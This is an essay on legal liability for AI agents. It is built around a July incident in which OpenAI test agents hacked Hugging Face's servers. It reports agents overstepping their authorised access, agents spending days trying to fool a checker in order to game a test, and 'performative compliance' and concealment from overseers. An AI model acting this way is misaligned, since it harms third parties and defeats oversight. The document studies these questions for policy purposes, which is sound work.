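The developer test resembles offences that the United Kingdom already uses against companies. Under the Bribery Act 2010, a company commits a crime if somebody working for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless it shows that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Since September 2025, large companies have faced a similar offence for fraud. The prosecutor must prove that an employee or other associate committed a fraud, intending to benefit the company or its clients, but not that any manager knew. The company must then prove that its precautions were reasonable. The punishment is an unlimited fine.

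The existing failure-to-prevent offences do not cover AI agents. A large chain of private hospitals may be guilty of failing to prevent fraud if a billing clerk inflates its invoices to insurers, but not if an AI agent does, because then nobody has committed a fraud for the chain to prevent. Hacking is also not on the list of crimes that a company can be guilty of failing to prevent.

A legislature could fix both problems by adding hacking to the list and asking whether the agent's conduct would have been a crime if a human had done it. California's SB 53 already defines some catastrophic risks this way. The requirement of an intention to benefit the company would be harder to adapt, since the July agents were trying to pass a test, and it might be simplest to leave it out.

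With those changes, the prosecutor would have to prove that the agents entered Hugging Face's servers without permission, and that a human who did this with the same information would have been guilty. OpenAI has published most of the necessary evidence. OpenAI would then have to show that its procedures were reasonable. It had alarms and staff who investigated them, but in June the on-call staff saw no need to stop the test. Much of the trial would concern policies, staffing and warnings, which lawyers can usually prove from company records, rather than an engineer's intent.

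American legislatures could probably copy this structure. The Constitution stops a court from presuming a defendant's intent, but it generally allows a statute to make the defendant prove a defence.

It is less clear what procedures a court should expect. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told the Senate subcommittee that AI agents do too much, too quickly, for people to supervise them in detail, so companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). "Reasonable procedures" might then come to mean whatever monitoring software most of the industry uses, regardless of how well it works.

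### Creating a risk

A failure-to-prevent offence applies only after something has gone wrong. Other offences punish people for creating a danger, so a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anybody has still committed a crime.

Britain applies the same idea to businesses. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, employers must protect the public from the risks of their work as far as is reasonably practicable. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the Science Museum in London, whose cooling towers contained the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease. The prosecutor did not have to show that anybody outside the museum had breathed in the bacteria.

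That statute covers only health and safety, but lawmakers could write a similar one for AI agents that might break into computers. Under such a law, OpenAI could have been guilty from 7 July, when it restarted the tests. The agents found the Hugging Face credentials three days later. The prosecutor would have to prove that the tests exposed outsiders to a real risk, and OpenAI would have to prove that it had done everything reasonably practicable to reduce that risk. An inspector who had learned of the June alarm could have acted before there was a victim.

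This kind of offence suits systems that hide what they do, because a prosecutor can prove the danger without establishing what the system did or what the agents or engineers intended.

It is hard to decide how much risk is too much. English courts ignore dangers that are fanciful or hypothetical, but nearly every capable AI agent poses some real risk. At the rate in Anthropic's records, a student who runs ten tests is very unlikely to cause an attack, while a company that runs 10,000 has about a one in three chance of causing one. A statute that ignored scale would either cover the student or exempt the company. Lawmakers could set a threshold based on the number of runs and the model's abilities, but they would have to revise it often.

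### The AI Kill Switch Act

In response to the intrusion, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in late July. On 6 August, Lieu urged Congress to pass it before the end of the year, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). The bill would require AI companies to be able to shut down, slow down or suspend their models. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a leading developer to shut down or restrict a dangerous model and to report incidents, with penalties of up to $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*.

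This bill would probably have made nobody liable for the July intrusion. OpenAI seems to have been able to turn its models off, since the agents ran on its own computers and it later deactivated the main model. The government had no reason to give an order during the attack, because not even OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face would not have received compensation either, since the penalties are for failing to keep or use the switch.

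A shutdown power would be more useful against a danger that somebody had noticed and that lasted for months. It would be less useful against an AGI that hid its conduct, because officials would not know they needed to act, or against one that had copied itself onto computers its developer did not control.

As written, the bill also leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Lieu calls these "a difficult problem", because a developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it. If the July agents had run on a downloaded copy of such a model, its developer could not have shut them down.

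### The July case under each rule

The table compares these proposals with current law. The failure-to-prevent and risk-creation rows show how a legislature might adapt British offences, but no bill described here would adapt them in that way.

| Rule | Who would be liable | What somebody must prove | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA | Probably nobody | A person or company intended the unauthorised access | In force |
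| AI Agent Accountability Act, developer test | OpenAI, if its safeguards were unreasonable | It knew or had reason to know that its agents could hack | Bill |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, operator test | OpenAI, if it or its agents were reckless | It knowingly ran the agents, and they caused damage or loss | Bill |
| Failure to prevent hacking by an AI agent | OpenAI, unless it proves reasonable procedures | The agents did what would be a crime for a human | UK law covers bribery, fraud and helping tax evasion, by people |
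| Creating a risk of hacking | OpenAI, unless it proves reasonable precautions | The tests put outsiders at real risk | UK law covers health and safety |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably nobody | The company could not stop its models or disobeyed an order | Bill |

OpenAI is the only likely defendant under any of these rules. In the gym chain example, the likely defendant depends more on the rule. Under the developer test, it would be the company that made the agent, while under a failure-to-prevent offence, it would be whoever the agent was working for. A large chain might have to prove that it had sensible procedures for software it could not inspect.

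### Whether existing law is enough

Some lawyers doubt that courts need much new law. Paul Ohm told senators that civil law might already apply to AI companies, and Roll Call reports that he praised the common law as "flexible and adaptable". Dickinson Wright lists negligence, product liability, contract, privacy and consumer protection among the rules that already apply to AI agents. Florida's attorney general is suing OpenAI, and its chief executive Sam Altman personally, under consumer protection law. The state wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails that a third party has approved.

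If suits like Florida's succeed, the case for new statutes will be weaker. Such suits have an advantage over new crimes, because a judge can adapt a civil remedy to the facts without sending anybody to prison under an untested standard. But Florida's suit would not compensate Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim. Ohm also asked Congress for strict liability, so Ohm's evidence supports critics of new criminal offences more than it supports doing nothing.

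President Trump and most of the Republicans on the subcommittee worry instead that regulation would slow American companies in their competition with China. On 29 September, the day before the hearing, the White House announced that AI executives had signed safety commitments, which Trump called "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could choose to stop being morally bound, Krishnan reports. Breaking those commitments would not have made OpenAI liable to anybody in July. The worry about China concerns the effects of new rules, and would apply even if everyone agreed that the present law left victims with nothing.

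A legislature could also make a smaller change that leaves criminal law as it is. In 2025 O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI*, suggested extending negligence liability to purely financial losses that an AI agent causes by acting unlawfully. Hugging Face could then recover its clean-up costs by proving that OpenAI was careless, without having to show property damage. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has proposed the CLAIM Act, which has a similar aim. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to the journalist Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

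### Duties for the AI system itself

O'Keefe and colleagues would go much further and place legal duties directly on AI agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, a capability close to AGI. They argue that the law should require such agents, at least in high-stakes work, to refuse illegal orders and to avoid illegal methods of carrying out legal ones. They call an agent that does this a "law-following AI", and one that serves its user regardless of the law an "AI henchman".

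Agency law has always assumed that agents have legal duties of their own. Suppose a minister tells a tax official to pull a journalist's records and look for something embarrassing. The official has no duty to obey an unlawful order, and may refuse out of conscience or fear of prosecution. If software does the official's job, that safeguard disappears unless somebody builds it in. O'Keefe and colleagues favor their proposal most strongly for government work, because legal immunities often protect the state and its officials from lawsuits afterwards.

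One proposal would give AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons, because the law can impose duties without granting rights. The law already does nearly the reverse for small children, who have rights but few duties. Under this proposal, an AI agent with duties and no rights would be a "legal actor". The proposal compares such an agent to a knife that can detect that someone is about to use it for murder and can retract its blade. Nobody blames an ordinary knife for a stabbing, but it would be reasonable to require this one to retract.

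The law already builds obedience into companies, as well as punishing those that break it. States grant charters only for lawful purposes, directors who deliberately make a company break the law breach their own duties, and courts can dissolve a company that keeps offending. Software is easier to shape than a company, and today's models can read a statute without anyone translating it into code.

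A court would still have to deal with offences that require a state of mind. O’Keefe and colleagues offer several methods, which would work as follows for a July agent that entered Hugging Face's servers:

- **What the agent had in front of it.** A rule could treat an agent as knowing any information it received while it was working. Its instructions limited it to one weakness in one piece of software, so it "knew" that the rest was out of bounds.
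- **What it wrote.** One agent's notes said that the user had authorised only the target server. This is good evidence of knowledge, but an agent that wrote nothing incriminating might be no more innocent.
- **What researchers find inside it.** Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, may one day show whether a model foresaw a result and treated it as a reason to act.
- **No state of mind at all.** Lawmakers could write a separate code for AI agents, with offences such as "unauthorised access*". The asterisk marks a version that asks only whether the agent did the forbidden act when a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected harm.

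The last method is the simplest, and it suits the proposal's purpose because a court can decide whether an agent should have stopped without deciding whether it deserves blame. According to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, most participants at a 2025 workshop on the idea preferred attributing whatever mental state best explains an AI system's behaviour to searching for its inner experience. Many remained sceptical of attributing mental states to AI at all.

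If an agent broke its duty, people would face the legal consequences, not the agent. O'Keefe and colleagues list duties that lawmakers could impose on anyone who develops, possesses, deploys or uses an AI agent. For example, a developer might have to take reasonable care to make its agents law-following. Hugging Face would then have to prove that OpenAI's agents were not law-following and that OpenAI had not taken reasonable care to make them so. The first looks easy to prove, since about 700 agents joined the attack and only a few refused. OpenAI could not reply that it needed agents willing to hack. Attacking the software inside the sandbox was lawful, so a law-following agent could have done that without attacking Hugging Face.

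For the most dangerous uses, O'Keefe and colleagues would require people to prove that an agent follows the law before they deploy it. But most of the July agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule that applied only at deployment would not have covered them. The duty would have to begin during development, when the model is unfinished and its developer is still finding out what it does.

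### How strictly an AI agent should obey

People often break minor laws, and legislators count on officials to overlook some of it. An AI agent running a delivery company would lose customers if it never let a van stop for ten seconds on a yellow line. In their workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues warn that automatic compliance could give force to rules that lawmakers never expected anyone to enforce so aggressively. Somebody would also have to decide whether an agent should follow a statute's literal words or its purpose, and that decision would apply to millions of cases at once.

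Some participants in the workshop complained that calling software a legal actor could draw attention away from its developer. Others thought the proposal did not go far enough, because a fair hearing on whether an agent broke the law might require giving it some rights, such as the right to a lawyer and to an appeal. The report accepts the second point. Duties without any rights may therefore be harder to maintain than the original article suggests, even if an agent needs far fewer rights than a company has.

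### An agent that only looks obedient

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds the legal part of the proposal quite practical. Spain recognises "entities without legal personhood", such as investment funds and the estates of deceased people. They have their own tax numbers and assets, and people can sue some of them directly. British authorised unit trusts are similar, and a regulator must approve them first. An AI agent could have the same status, with a fund to pay fines and damages. A regulator could approve it before use, check it again after any major retraining, and suspend it if it kept trying to break the law.

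If OpenAI had set up such a fund, Hugging Face could have claimed against it, but only up to the amount it held. If Hugging Face lost $8 million and the fund held $5 million, Hugging Face would be $3 million short unless it could also sue OpenAI. The Spanish and British models protect the people behind an entity from automatic liability, so lawmakers who borrowed them would have to avoid protecting careless developers as well.

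The main criticism, from Hernandez Delgado, is that nobody knows how to make an advanced model reliably follow any rule, whether from a statute or a philosophy book. The danger is "performative compliance", in which a model learns to obey the law only while people are testing it.

The July agents did something close to this. They had a rule against using any other route to the flags. They could have submitted stolen flags almost immediately, but they expected a program to check how they had obtained them, so they spent days looking for a way to fool it. An agent that treats rules as checks to get past would treat a legal-compliance test the same way.

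Hernandez Delgado also argues that law is not as different from morality as O'Keefe and colleagues suggest. They prefer law as a standard because elected legislatures make it and courts can settle disputes about it. But an agent that follows only the letter of the law will look for loopholes. If told never to enter a competitor's computer, for example, it might pay a contractor to do it. To follow the spirit of the law, an agent has to understand the rule's purpose, which takes some of the moral judgement that relying on law was supposed to avoid.

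This is a fair criticism, although human employees face the same problem and have court decisions to learn from. Hernandez Delgado recommends adding to the idea rather than abandoning it. The additions are tests that look for differences between supervised and unsupervised behaviour, training that makes lawful conduct part of how a model describes itself, and continued monitoring with power to restrict the model after release. All three would help a developer show that it had taken reasonable care, whichever statute applied.

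### What a penalty would have to cost

If nobody can build an agent that obeys the law for its own sake, the alternative is to ensure that breaking the law brings more loss than gain. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to treat the law as a standard for their own conduct, as Hart thought people can, whether or not the agents have any inner attitude toward it. They think an agent that is merely its user's henchman would behave like Holmes's "bad man" and obey mainly to keep its user out of trouble.

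The legal scholars Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor are more optimistic about the bad man. They accept that in "hard AI crimes", where a system does something criminal and no human is to blame, blaming the system would be meaningless. But they think penalties could still deter a system that weighs advantages and disadvantages, because it would count a penalty as a disadvantage. In their view, such a system is closer than any human to the perfectly rational person in economics textbooks.

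Concealment makes deterrence expensive. Suppose a system can commit a fraud that does $1 million of harm, and the authorities catch one such fraud in four. A $1 million penalty would cost it only $250,000 on average. To make the average penalty equal the harm, lawmakers must divide the harm by the chance of catching it:

- Caught one time in four: $1 million ÷ 1/4 = $4 million
- Caught one time in twenty: $1 million ÷ 1/20 = $20 million

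A payer can lose only what it has. If whoever pays the penalty has $10 million, the results are:

| Chance of being caught | Penalty needed | Amount the payer can pay | Average penalty per fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | $4 million | $4 million | $1 million |
| 1 in 10 | $10 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| 1 in 20 | $20 million | $10 million | $500,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $100 million | $10 million | $100,000 |

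A fraud that earns $600,000 is unprofitable in the first two rows and profitable in the last two. A large developer could pay $20 million, but a start-up might not be able to, and most of the ring-fenced funds that a regulator might require would be too small.

Higher penalties also make hiding fraud more valuable. With a $4 million penalty, a system that reduces its chance of being caught from one in four to one in twenty saves an average of $800,000 per fraud. With a $20 million penalty, the same reduction saves $4 million. The same calculation applies to a company that could avoid discovering its system's frauds by not monitoring it. Lawmakers could respond by punishing concealment separately, or by greatly reducing the penalty for companies that find and report a fraud themselves.

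Insurance can weaken the effect further. O'Keefe and colleagues note in their workshop report that liability makes insured developers more careful only when insurers can price the risk accurately or help to reduce it. Insurers do not seem to have managed this for cybersecurity.

All this assumes that the penalty reaches whoever makes the decision. A company that has to pay $4 million has an obvious reason to change its software, but it is much less clear why a penalty would influence the software itself, which, as Kolt points out, has nothing of its own to lose. An individual penalty might not have deterred the July agents that gave up their own chance of success to help the group.

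Developers can impose a kind of penalty during training. Unlike a fine, it is not limited by the offender's assets, because it is only a number, but the chance of detection still matters. If a model gains one point whenever it cheats unnoticed, and its trainers catch it one time in twenty, the penalty must exceed 19 points for cheating to lower the model's average score. A penalty that large could teach the model not to cheat, or it could teach the model to avoid only the cheating its trainers can detect.

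### Giving AI systems something to lose

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, two of the scholars behind the A-corp proposal, have argued for giving advanced AI systems some private rights, such as the rights to own property and make contracts. Their argument concerns an AGI whose goals people do not share. They reason that such a system has strong reason to hide its goals and resist if it owns nothing and people will change or delete it once they discover what it wants. Letting it earn money and spend it on its goals would mean it could get more by trading with people than by fighting them, and would give it something to forfeit if it broke the law. The workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues treats this as a possible alternative if law-following AI does not arrive in time.

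The argument depends on the system having fairly stable goals that money can serve. The July agents do not fit that description. Their goals came from a test that OpenAI had set, and nothing suggests that acquiring property was one of them. They used other people's credentials when that was useful, and having their own bank accounts would not obviously have stopped them.

Even an AGI that did want money would be deterred by the threat of losing it only if it had enough to lose. The better the system was at hiding, the more money lawmakers would have to let it hold. If the authorities catch one fraud in twenty, the system needs $20 million before the threat of losing it is large enough to deter a $1 million fraud. It could also use that money to buy a great deal of computing power, or to hire people who would not ask what their work was for.

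Hernandez Delgado describes a draft proposal by Gabriel Weil, another legal scholar, for rewarding an AI system without giving it rights. Trusted people would act as intermediaries and make an enforceable contract with, for example, the system's developer. The developer would have to provide a benefit if the system met agreed standards, and the intermediaries would promise the system to deliver that benefit in whatever form it had asked for. Suppose an AGI that manages a port asks for $50,000 of computing time for a mathematics project if it passes a year of audits. The intermediaries could sue the developer if it failed to pay, but the AGI could not sue anyone, so it would have to trust the intermediaries. The developer would rely on the audits, because a system that fooled the auditors for a year would collect the same reward.
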